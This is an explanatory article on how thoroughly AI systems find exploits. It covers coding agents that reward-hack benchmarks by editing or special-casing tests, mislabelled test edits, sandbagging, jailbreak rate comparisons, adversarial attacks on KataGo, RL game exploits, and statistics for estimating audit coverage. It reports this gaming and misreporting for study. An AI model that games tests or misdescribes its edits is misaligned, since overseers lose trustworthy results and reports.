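# How exhaustively do current AI systems search for exploits?

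## What would count as an exhaustive search for exploits?

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to open, change and run the files in a software project. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make the tests pass in a project where one test fails. A test is a short program that runs the code on an example and compares the result with the right answer, so the programmer takes the failure as a sign of a bug and wants the bug fixed. But if the agent can edit the test files, it can make every test pass without fixing the bug, either by deleting the failing test or by changing its "right answer" to whatever the faulty code returns.

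*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark in which at least one test in each task contradicts the written specification. No correct program can pass, so any pass shows that the agent took a shortcut. Agents took four kinds of shortcut: rewriting the tests, returning an object for which every comparison is true, counting calls to a function so that it could give different answers to the same input, and special-casing, which means checking for the exact input in a test and returning the answer that the test expects.

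An *exploit* is a way to get the rewarded or desired result through a flaw in the rules, software or scoring, instead of the way the designers intended. The flaw itself is the *loophole*; in the example, it is the agent's write access to the tests that grade it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used for training or testing without doing the intended task. The two overlap heavily, but each can occur without the other. A program that breaks into a stranger's server uses an exploit, but it isn't reward hacking if no one is measuring its performance. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on tests it can see and tests it cannot. An agent that stores the visible tests in a lookup table would produce this gap. So would an agent that writes features that work individually but fail together,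 which could result from careless engineering without any exploit.

Using an exploit also does not imply hiding it. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave a small language model repair jobs in which two tests contradicted each other. The model edited the contradictory test in nine of the 12 runs where the instructions did not forbid this. It reported the edit all nine times, sometimes describing it as correcting a typo.

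### Three processes that find exploits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Training can therefore reinforce an exploit that the model found by accident, even if nobody, including the model, understood why it worked. *Steering RL Training* describes an environment that allows this. The setup code defines the tests before the model's own code runs, so the model's code can overwrite the functions that are supposed to check it. But training cannot reinforce an exploit that appears in none of the attempts, because that exploit never earns a reward.

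An agent can also find an exploit after training, during a single task, by listing the files, reading the test script, trying a command and looking at the output. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, puts the solution template, some of the test cases and the script that runs them in one folder, and lets the agent view, edit and run all of it. The agent may find the loophole just by reading the script, without needing past rewards to guide it there.

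Another kind of search is the audit, in which someone sets a system to look for flaws. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training other programs solely to beat it. These programs do not play Go well, but they won by steering KataGo into blind spots that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited before. They also learned by trial and reinforcement, but people had chosen the target.

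An audit of this sort is *directed search*. *Unasked search* is when a system finds exploits during an ordinary task, without being told to look for flaws. In unasked search, an agent whose only goal is to pass the tests has no reason to look for the trick with the comparison operators once it has edited a test. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing tests (over 79% of their successful cheats), while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds of cheat more than 14% of the time. This does not establish that the Claude models could not have found the other three kinds. An auditor should keep searching after its first find, so its failure to find more is better evidence of the limits of what it can find.

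### Every exploit, or every exploit people can think of

In the absolute and ordinary sense of the word, an exhaustive search finds every exploit there is. Outside small closed problems, this is close to useless as a test. Nobody has the full list to check against, so *coverage*, the share of all existing exploits that a search finds, can only be estimated. Under Rice's theorem, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites, no computable method can decide, for programs in general, whether a program will show some particular non-trivial behaviour. So there is also no universal procedure that can certify that a piece of software has no exploits left.

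It is unclear even how to count exploits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) kept training new attackers against improved versions of KataGo. Most of the reliable attacks led KataGo to lose a large ring of its own stones, but they differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and handle all the variants equally well, but versions of KataGo that had learned to counter one variant lost to the next. The variants could be counted as one exploit or as half a dozen, and that choice changes the total number of exploits an exhaustive search would have to find.

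Rice's theorem does not rule out an exhaustive search of a particular small case, and tic-tac-toe is easy to search exhaustively. But whether the search is exhaustive depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) points out that a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical computer, and imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, connects to the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

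The relative reading asks for less. Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose pages on AI alignment are largely Yudkowsky's work, gives it a name. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to some group of people and within some domain, if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy those people can think of. Write *a* for the strategy the agent chooses, *H* for the set of strategies the people can name, and *U* for how well a strategy can be expected to serve the agent's preferences. Then the agent is *instrumentally efficient* if, whenever it has to choose,

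U(a) ≥ U(h) for every h in H.

People use the idea of efficiency to criticise predictions. Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with one simple goal, will follow plan X, and someone else points out that plan Y would make more paperclips. An efficient maximizer will not follow X unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. It may well not follow Y either, since there may be a plan Z that neither person thought of.

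On Arbital's account, an agent can be efficient only if it can search at least as wide a range of strategies as people can. Otherwise, people would beat it whenever the best available strategy was one that they could conceive of and it could not. This requirement applies across a whole domain, where different exploits are available at different times. On a single occasion, an agent with an excellent honest route to its goal can be efficient without using any exploit, and an agent with one perfect exploit doesn't need to find others. Efficiency also never requires an agent to find exploits that no person could think of.

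One of Arbital's two analogies, the stock market, illustrates a related concept called *epistemic efficiency*. An agent is epistemically efficient when people cannot predict the direction of its errors. Share prices are sometimes badly wrong, but people cannot reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of large American companies over a month. Arbital acknowledges that the analogy goes no further, because a market sets prices and does not choose between strategies, so no one can pay a stock exchange to design the best possible nuclear plant.

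The analogy is weaker still for exploits, because leaving an exploit unused means passing up a certain gain, and a system may do that even if others cannot drain its resources. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which Nate Soares wrote up from an argument between the two of them, covers this distinction. Wentworth argues that markets cannot be drained of resources but do sometimes pass up certain gains. Suppose Alice and Bob make up a market that is offered two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Taking both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off, but the market refuses each trade because each has a loser. Soares replies that clever traders would accept both and split the profit, but he grants that many existing optimizers are worse at taking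 certain gains than at avoiding being drained.

Chess is a better example. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a 1985 engine, which might visibly move its queen too often, with a 2015 engine, in which an ordinary player can't detect any such habit. If the newer engine makes a move that looks odd to that player, the sensible conclusion is that the player has missed something. Arbital's pages disagree about whether the engine is efficient relative to everyone. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* puts computer chess at about that level in 2016, because human advice seemed to have stopped helping the machines, but marks the claim as needing a citation. The main page says that when a modern chess program's move looks like a mistake, it may be one, and that no efficient agents are known outside very limited domains.

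### What a miss proves, and what a find proves

Because the definition uses "always" and "every", one counterexample is enough to show that a system doesn't meet it. KataGo's developers added positions from the original attack to its training, but Tseng and colleagues still trained an attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. That version was running 65,536 steps of look-ahead search per move, when 64 suffice for superhuman play, yet it overlooked a danger that amateurs readily learn to see. So in some positions, people can name a move that serves KataGo's goal of winning better than the one it picks. The attacked versions of KataGo were therefore not efficient at Go relative to people. This result doesn't extend to chess engines or to KataGo's play in ordinary positions, which remained far beyond any human's.

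A missed exploit counts only if people with the agent's information and options could have named it. Researchers who plant a loophole in a test have information the agent lacks, because they know where the loophole is. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* addresses this by including specifications, logs or error messages in the problem descriptions, from which a solver could in principle deduce the loophole. Without such clues, a failure to find a planted exploit may only show that the exploit was well hidden.

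The number of new exploits a machine finds does not, by itself, show how many it missed. Suppose a piece of software has 100 exploits and people have found 20 of them. A machine then finds 30, of which 25 are new. This is an impressive audit, and it proves that the machine reaches places people had not, but the machine has missed 70 exploits, including 15 that people found. Yudkowsky makes the general point that an AI may search a different part of the space than a person while being less competent overall, and he suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description. The machine might still be efficient for some purpose if its best exploit is as good as the best one people found, because efficiency compares only the best exploits.

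### Four reasons an exploit goes unused

If the agent in the failing-test example hands in its work with the test file unchanged, it may never have opened the file or thought of the exploit, in which case the exploit was *not reached*. Or it may have read the file and seen the loophole without realising it was one, in which case the exploit was *not recognised*. EleutherAI's hints can expose this second failure because the evidence is in the text in front of the agent.

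An agent may also recognise an exploit, try it and fail. In one version of their experiment, Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring, so an agent that had edited them had found an exploit but gained nothing from it. In other cases, the agent may make a mistake in carrying out the exploit. One of EleutherAI's 26 kinds of exploitable checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change those inputs to cases with known answers. An agent could notice this and still write the code incorrectly.

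Finally, the agent may have *declined* the exploit, meaning that it saw the exploit and could have used it but chose not to. The best evidence for this comes from changing only the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of impossible programming tasks when the prompt was loosely worded, but on 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. On a harder set, giving it the option of handing the problem to a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Ghosh got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from late 2026. It cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, and on one of the same 60 after a sentence was added telling it not to special-case tests.

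The change of wording plainly did not remove the ability. What happened in each run is less certain, because an instruction can also steer an agent away before it reaches the exploit. Test results can also understate ability because a model underperforms on purpose (*sandbagging*) or because poor prompts and tools hold it back (an *elicitation gap*).

An agent that declines to use an exploit can still be efficient, because the definition judges a strategy by the agent's own preferences, and the agent may prefer an honest failure to a dishonest pass. This is the right standard, but it makes efficiency hard to test, since any miss can be explained by saying that the agent preferred to miss. That explanation isn't available in Go and chess, where the goal is fixed in advance. A language model's apparent preferences shift with a sentence in the prompt, so an investigator needs separate evidence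 of what the model was trying to do before calling an unused exploit a mistake.

### A short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient

A comment below Arbital's main page gives an argument that no sufficiently capable system could have a flaw of KataGo's kind. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased. If it knew of a bias, it would correct it.
2. Superintelligences are by definition better than people at predicting the remaining error in their own predictions.

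Suppose people can predict an error that a superintelligence makes in some task. The superintelligence can predict the error too, by the second premise, and would then have corrected it, by the first. So there is no such error, and the superintelligence is efficient at every task. (The comment's last line has "efficient" where it should have "inefficient", but the intention is clear.) The proof is about errors in estimates. It applies to exploits only if choosing a strategy that people can see is inferior counts as the same kind of error.

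The weak point is the word "better" in the second premise. If it means better on average, the conclusion does not follow, because the system can still miss the one error that people see. If it means better in every instance, the premise already assumes that the system is efficient at checking itself, which is most of what the proof was meant to show. The proof also assumes that a system able to predict an error will do so in time, but a system with limited computing power has to choose which of its own judgements to double-check.

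The second premise is false for current systems. KataGo, for example, plays Go better than people do but is worse at foreseeing this blunder.

The first premise, that knowing of a fault is enough to correct it, is not much stronger. Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and the program trained against it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. People had identified the bias and trained the program to correct it, but the correction did not carry over to close variants. Language models can describe a known error but may still make it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports on agents that set up software and sometimes made substitutes for missing components. Instructions not to do this made it less common but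 did not end it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. This is weaker evidence than the Go games, because the samples were small and an agent that values a finished installation above the rule is not making an error by its own preferences. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the premise.

### Does anything depend on efficiency?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected on the Arbital page that very few of the arguments he had seen about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency. He took it to mean roughly "smarter in every way", whereas the systems people usually worry about are smarter in some ways. In his view, not much changes for safety or economic value when humans lose their last advantage. He considered efficiency sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none. He added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem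 easier.

The reply there is that efficiency is very plausible to expect, given enough cognitive power, and that it compactly answers anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will follow a plan that a person can see how to improve. The reply also distinguishes superintelligences from corporations, which persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see. But it concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". It also claims that an AI cannot play superhuman chess unless it is efficient at chess, which looks wrong. Arbital's own list of ability levels allows for a machine that is strongly superhuman but still makes moves a human master can see are bad, and such a machine has existed in Go.

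On exploits, Christiano is right about arguments for danger. To show that an AI might find a damaging loophole, one needs only a single loophole and a decent chance that the system finds it. According to Arbital's list, an AI at the level of the best human experts will probably see the strategies that people see, even if it is well short of efficiency. But some arguments for safety require a more thorough search. Suppose a company has an AI audit its software, the audit finds nothing, and the company concludes that a human attacker would find nothing either. That conclusion depends on the audit having missed nothing that people could find, which the system's long record of brilliant discoveries would not establish.

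## How can coverage be measured when no one knows every exploit?

A company that relies on an AI audit needs to know what share of its software's flaws the audit found, but the audit report gives only the number found, not the total. Published collections of AI exploits have the same gap. A list of 80 exploits doesn't show whether the systems had 100 chances to find one or 100,000. People write up exploits because they are surprising or funny, but hardly anyone writes up a loophole that an agent missed, usually because nobody knew it was there. For similar reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the reward-hacking cases from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as examples from particular tasks and not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

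To get a total for measuring coverage, researchers can plant exploits, test on flaws that people have already found, fix what a search found and search again, or compare the results of independent searches. All four methods have biases, most of which make a search look more complete than it is.

### Planted flaws and known flaws

A *planted exploit* is a loophole that researchers put in a test on purpose so they can count how often AI systems miss it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, adopted this method because the alternative, reading transcripts afterwards, is slow for people and unreliable for language models. They gave agents text games such as Wordle with a mock file system. In some games a hidden file held the solution, and in others the game's source code had a bug. Software flagged any agent that read the file or used the bug.

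Planting exploits limits the test to ones that a person thought of. An agent that sees the hidden file but declines to open it also counts as a miss, so the result measures whether agents use exploits, not whether they find them. The result also varies a good deal with the kind of exploit, and it depends on the number of planted flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) put between one and nine vulnerabilities into each file of code. In C programs, Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 91% of the flaws when each file had one and 39% when each had nine. The paper attributes the drop to a tendency to give up after a few finds. A test designer could therefore have reported either figure as the model's *recall*, the share of known flaws that a search finds.

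Known flaws are more realistic. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, used flaws that Airbnb had found and fixed in its own software. Each flaw must have been in the code just before its fix and gone just after. The researchers gave an agent the code from just before each of 49 fixes, without describing the flaw, and a second model judged whether the agent's findings would have dealt with it. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 69% of the flaws (95% confidence interval 56% to 81%).

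Those 49 flaws came from outsiders Airbnb pays for reports, security firms it hires to attack its systems, and its own engineers. Flaws in authorisation, which let people see or do things they shouldn't, were heavily over-represented. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute this to how the three groups find flaws, and they corrected for it partly by judgement. But no correction can add flaws that all three groups missed, so the 69% is probably too high as an estimate of coverage. It is a fair guide to how the model compares with the people who had looked, which is close to measuring instrumental efficiency.

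Public lists of flaws have proved very incomplete. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a review with co-authors at the American standards agency NIST, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times more common. Some of the increase may be due to more people looking. Even so, a model could have found every flaw known in 2025 and still missed all of those old bugs.

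### One flaw, a hundred attempts

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so one miss is weak evidence that a model cannot find a flaw. Let *p* be the *discovery rate*, the probability that one independent attempt finds a given exploit. An attempt misses with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one find is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

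In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured p for a flaw he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory that it has already released. He gave o3, then a new OpenAI model, the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw. His prompt told it to look for use-after-free bugs and to prefer reporting nothing to reporting a false alarm. He ran the prompt 100 times.

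The o3 model found the flaw in eight of 100 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counted 28 false reports. (These counts add up to 102, so either a few runs produced more than one report or one of the counts is slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw (p = 0.08), ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it and 36 runs have a 95% chance. But eight finds in 100 runs is a rough measurement, compatible with a p from about 4% to 15%, so reaching 95% could take as few as 20 runs or as many as 70. Those 36 runs would also produce about ten false reports and three correct ones, which someone would have to sort out. Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw in its 100 runs, but that doesn't show that it couldn't. A model with a p of 3% would miss the flaw in all 100 runs about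 once in 20 such experiments.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all of ksmbd's command handlers, and its success rate in finding the known flaw fell to one in 100 runs. At that rate, 36 runs have a 30% chance of finding the flaw, and reaching 95% takes about 300. With the longer input, o3 also found a similar flaw in the code for logging off, which Heelan had not known about. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. Models have improved a great deal since, and the experiment is now mostly useful for showing how the chance of finding a flaw changes with the number of runs. It also shows that the discovery rate depends on the flaw, the model, the prompt and the amount of code.

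### Why repeated runs find less than the formula predicts

Heelan's runs were separate calls with the same text, so the formula suits them well. It gives wrong results when people apply it to many flaws at once with an average success rate for p.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) describes agents that tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. One run succeeded on 56 and an identical run on 52. If each flaw had the same chance of success, two runs together should have covered about 79 flaws, and three runs about 90. The two runs actually covered 63. A third attempt at the remaining 37 added one, and further attempts added none, for a final total of 64.

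The likely reason is that p differs from flaw to flaw. Both runs succeeded on 45 flaws, which were presumably easy for this agent, and about 36 seem to have been beyond it. Chance could make much difference only on the few in between. Across all 100 flaws, the runs' results are correlated even if each run starts fresh, because a failure suggests that the flaw is hard and that the next run will fail too.

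Using the average discovery rate for every flaw can greatly understate how many flaws remain. Suppose that discovery rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the average is 50%. With p = 0.5, the formula gives one flaw in 1,024 left after ten runs. The correct method is to average (1 − p)^k over all the flaws, which gives 1/(k + 1), or one flaw in 11. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for a family of such distributions, the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of k, far more slowly than the exponential decline that a single p implies.

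Runs can also be correlated because they share a scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. If the scaffold never shows the model a file, no number of runs will find the flaws in it. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans with the model gpt-5-mini started from the same 30,594 candidate locations. Together they flagged 243 locations as buggy, of which 56 came up in every run and 55 in only one. An average run flagged about 134. According to the paper, nearly 98% of the omissions occurred when a run reached a location but dismissed as a false alarm what another run had called a bug. Some of these dismissals may have been right, since a flagged location is not a confirmed flaw.

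### Searching again, and comparing two searches

If developers fix everything a search found and a second search turns up more, the first was incomplete. If each search finds the same fraction of the flaws present, the two results also give an estimate of the total. For example, if the first search finds 20 flaws and the second finds 10, fixing the first 20 must have halved the number present, so there were 40 to begin with. In practice, searches find the easy flaws first, so the second search finds a smaller fraction of what remains and the estimate is too low. A patch can also create new flaws or block only one variant of an exploit, as happened repeatedly with KataGo.

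Comparing two searches of the same software avoids the patching. The method comes from ecology, where biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that searcher A finds 20 flaws and searcher B finds 15, with ten in common. A has found ten of B's 15, or two thirds. If the searches are independent, B's finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, so A has probably found two thirds of all of them too, and the total is 30. In general, the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate* is

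N = (finds of A × finds of B) / (finds in common),

here 20 × 15 / 10. The two searchers have found 25 different flaws between them, which leaves about five unfound.

Two runs of one model can serve as the two searches. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that an average run recovered between 68% and 91% of the validated flaws that two runs found together, depending on the model. If both runs found about the same number, the Lincoln–Petersen method estimates that a single run found between 52% and 91% of all the flaws. This estimate is lower because it accounts for flaws that both runs missed. It probably still overstates coverage, because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find.

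### Flaws seen once and flaws seen twice

With more than two runs, the most informative flaws are the rare ones. If many flaws turned up in only one run, many others probably turned up in none. Let S be the number of different flaws found in n runs, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. *Chao's estimate* of the total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂).

Statisticians regard it as a lower bound, because any number of flaws could be too rare to have been found. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next find will be new is f₁ divided by the total number of finds, counting repeats.

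For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Snyk, which sells a code scanner, had several language models scan the same code five times each. The models reported 161 different findings that were not on the scanner's list, of which 80 appeared in only one run, 24 in two and 22 in all five. Chao's formula gives an estimated total of at least 268, so the five runs had produced at most about 60% of what the models would eventually report. Counting repeats, the models reported these findings 355 times, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next such finding is new is 80/355, or 23%.

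However, nobody had confirmed these findings, and false alarms tend to differ from run to run, which inflates f₁. The findings that matched the scanner's list were much steadier, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs. To estimate the number of flaws, an investigator has to confirm the findings before counting them. The same statistics can also measure knowledge. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly asks models for the names of theorems and estimates how many more they know, which changes the models' ranking.

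Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) introduced these methods to software testing. It applied them to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of partly random inputs and watch for crashes. Böhme treated each input as an animal caught in a forest and each path through the software as a species. In one experiment, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. The Chao estimate of the total was about 6,370 paths, of which AFL had found 78%.

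After a day, the estimated coverage was 98%, which implies a total of about 5,200 paths. That total was too low, as AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The total estimated after 12 hours was probably too high, as Böhme's final estimate was 5,408. One reason for such errors is that AFL learns as it goes. For example, Böhme's method predicted that the share of the library's statements run by the tests would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. An AI agent that changes its approach halfway through an audit would presumably cause the same problem.

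AFL did not crash the library during that week. Böhme argues that a run without crashes is still informative, because the Good–Turing estimator gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input reveals a crash. He adds that all these estimates hold only for inputs that AFL can generate, so the bound gives little assurance against an attacker with a different tool.

### The rising cost of the next flaw

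In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found that, across nearly 300 programs, finding each additional flaw or reaching each additional stretch of code required exponentially more machines, whereas finding the same flaws in half the time required only twice as many.

Böhme and Falk's explanation uses the repeated-attempt formula, summed over flaws with different discovery rates. If each flaw is half as likely to turn up in one attempt as the flaw before it, each doubling of the number of attempts can be expected to reveal roughly one more flaw. The rule fails if all flaws are equally easy to find, but their measurements fit the case of unequal discovery rates well.

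This is a problem for tests that use known flaws, because extra computing power can push recall close to 100% while adding only a few new discoveries. It is unclear how far the rule applies to language models, although Heelan thinks of them much as he thinks of fuzzers, as ways of sampling from a distribution. The rule also describes the effect of running more of the same searcher, whereas a better model can raise the discovery rates of many flaws at once. The old bugs that surfaced in 2026 may be an example.

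### Shared blind spots

The two searchers with ten finds in common would still estimate a total of 30 flaws if the software had another 30 that neither of them could ever find. Their counts would stay at 20, 15 and ten, but the true total would be 60. Repeating the searches would not correct the estimate. Chao's formula fails in the same way, because a flaw that no searcher can find never adds to f₁ or f₂, and Good–Turing does not account for it either.

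Lincoln–Petersen can give too low an estimate even when every flaw has some chance of being found. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws that each searcher finds 90% of the time and 40 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, each searcher finds 22 flaws, with between 16 and 17 in common, so the estimate is about 29 flaws instead of 60. The estimate will be too high if A looks only at the login code and B only at the payment code, because they will have few finds in common. Counting two reports of the same flaw as different flaws also makes the estimate too high.

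The first kind of error looks more likely for AI searchers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Neither study concerns security flaws, but both suggest that using models from different companies is a poor guarantee of independence.

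Security reports on Linux also overlap. Willy Tarreau, a developer on the kernel's security list, said in April 2026 that the list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison 2026). Under the kernel's documentation on *security bugs*, people should now treat any bug they found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed the duplicates on researchers running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

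Torvalds's explanation for those duplicates suggests that the tools keep finding the same flaws and missing the same others. Under Lincoln–Petersen, such a large overlap would instead imply that few flaws are left. Some of the duplicates must also come from the number of reports. Telling these explanations apart would require a different kind of searcher, such as a skilled person working without the tools.

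### Rates that do not belong in one average

Averaging exploit rates from many tests can mislead, because the tests may allow different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 attempts at each request and counted a success if the best one worked, while the rival had a single scored attempt. A method that works on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried plain requests with no jailbreak 50 times each on a small Llama 2 model and got an 83% success rate.

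Errors in judging can also make two systems with the same failure rate look different. In another of their examples, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured failure rates are 46% and 60% on average.

Exploit tests also differ in what there is to find and in the scaffold. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban don't combine incompatible outcomes into one figure, and the Airbnb results suggest that this is wise. The two Airbnb tests drew their flaws from the same records, but different models did best. Sonnet 4.6 was best at searching a whole repository for an existing flaw. GPT-5.5 was best at reviewing the particular change that had introduced a flaw, scoring 57% after a round of automated improvements to the prompt.

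## What has reinforcement learning found, and what has it passed over?

Heelan ran o3 100 times to measure one discovery rate, whereas reinforcement learning can involve millions of attempts. That is enough for even a very rare exploit to turn up by chance, and training can then make the system use it often. In this way, systems have found exploits that people had missed for decades. They have also overlooked a weakness that an amateur could use after being shown how.

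### How an accident becomes a habit

The part of a reinforcement-learning system that chooses actions is its *policy*, and during training it chooses partly at random. Suppose a policy picks among several strategies. Strategy i has probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, and r̄ is the policy's average reward over all its attempts. In the simplest kind of training, known as policy gradient, an update changes the policy's preference for strategy i, on average, in proportion to

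pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

If the policy never tries an exploit, pᵢ is zero and so is the update. If the policy does try it, the preference for it grows only if its score is above average. An exploit that meets both conditions spreads slowly at first. If it earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the update is proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is about 250 times larger when the policy uses the exploit half the time than when it uses it once in a thousand attempts. An exploit can therefore stay very rare for much of a training run and then quickly become dominant.

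Most exploits take more than one action. If one requires ten particular actions in a row and the policy chooses at random among four options at each step, it will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. With 20 actions, it will do so about once in a trillion. The odds are much better if the early actions earn points, because training can then reinforce them one at a time. If they earn nothing, the policy gets no signal until it completes the whole sequence by luck.

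*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used learning agents to look for bugs in a video game. One wall lacked the invisible surface that should stop players. A scripted agent that followed the game's navigation map never walked through the wall, but a learning agent soon learned to do so to collect its reward. The agent had to jump onto two thin ledges to reach another goal, and it got there only at the end of training.

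### Exploits that training found

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game used in an internal benchmark, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The post gives no figure for the amount of training. The exploit was probably easy to learn, because each target raised the score immediately and the agent could build up the loop piece by piece.

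The Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms, had a bug that was harder to find. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) searched for good policies with *evolution strategies*, an alternative to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a policy, played one game with each, took a weighted average of the best 50 and repeated the process. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours.

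The algorithm found two exploits. In the first, the agent jumped off the platform when an enemy was beside it, the enemy followed, and the points for killing it earned the agent a new life. In the second, the agent finished the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The platforms started to blink, the game never moved on to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the first exploit was a known bug. After decades of play, the second was still new even to the game's original developers, though they had worked on a different version.

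This is as good an example as any of a machine finding what people had missed, but the discovery depended heavily on luck. In the paper's main comparison, only one of three Q\*bert runs found the blinking platforms. The other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. None of the three runs of a related algorithm, given the same computing time, averaged more than 12,775 points. Even the successful policy failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions.

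The same algorithm that found a bug unknown to a game's developers did badly at Seaquest, a game about a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. In most runs, the agent dived to the bottom and fired left and right until the oxygen ran out, without learning to come up for air. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a local optimum because it scores so much better than random play that the algorithm has trouble moving away from it.

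*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) gives training times for a series of discoveries. Teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps, and received no direct reward for touching them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to use the objects to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb ramps into the shelters, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and "surf" to the shelter, moving the box while standing on it.

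Surfing depended on a quirk of the simulated physics that was present from the first game. But a seeker that surfed by accident before the hiders began locking the ramps would have gained little, because using a ramp normally worked just as well. Surfing appeared late partly because it first had to become more useful than the alternatives. Researchers who had stopped after 100 million games might have concluded that the simulator was sound.

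### When the reward is too far away

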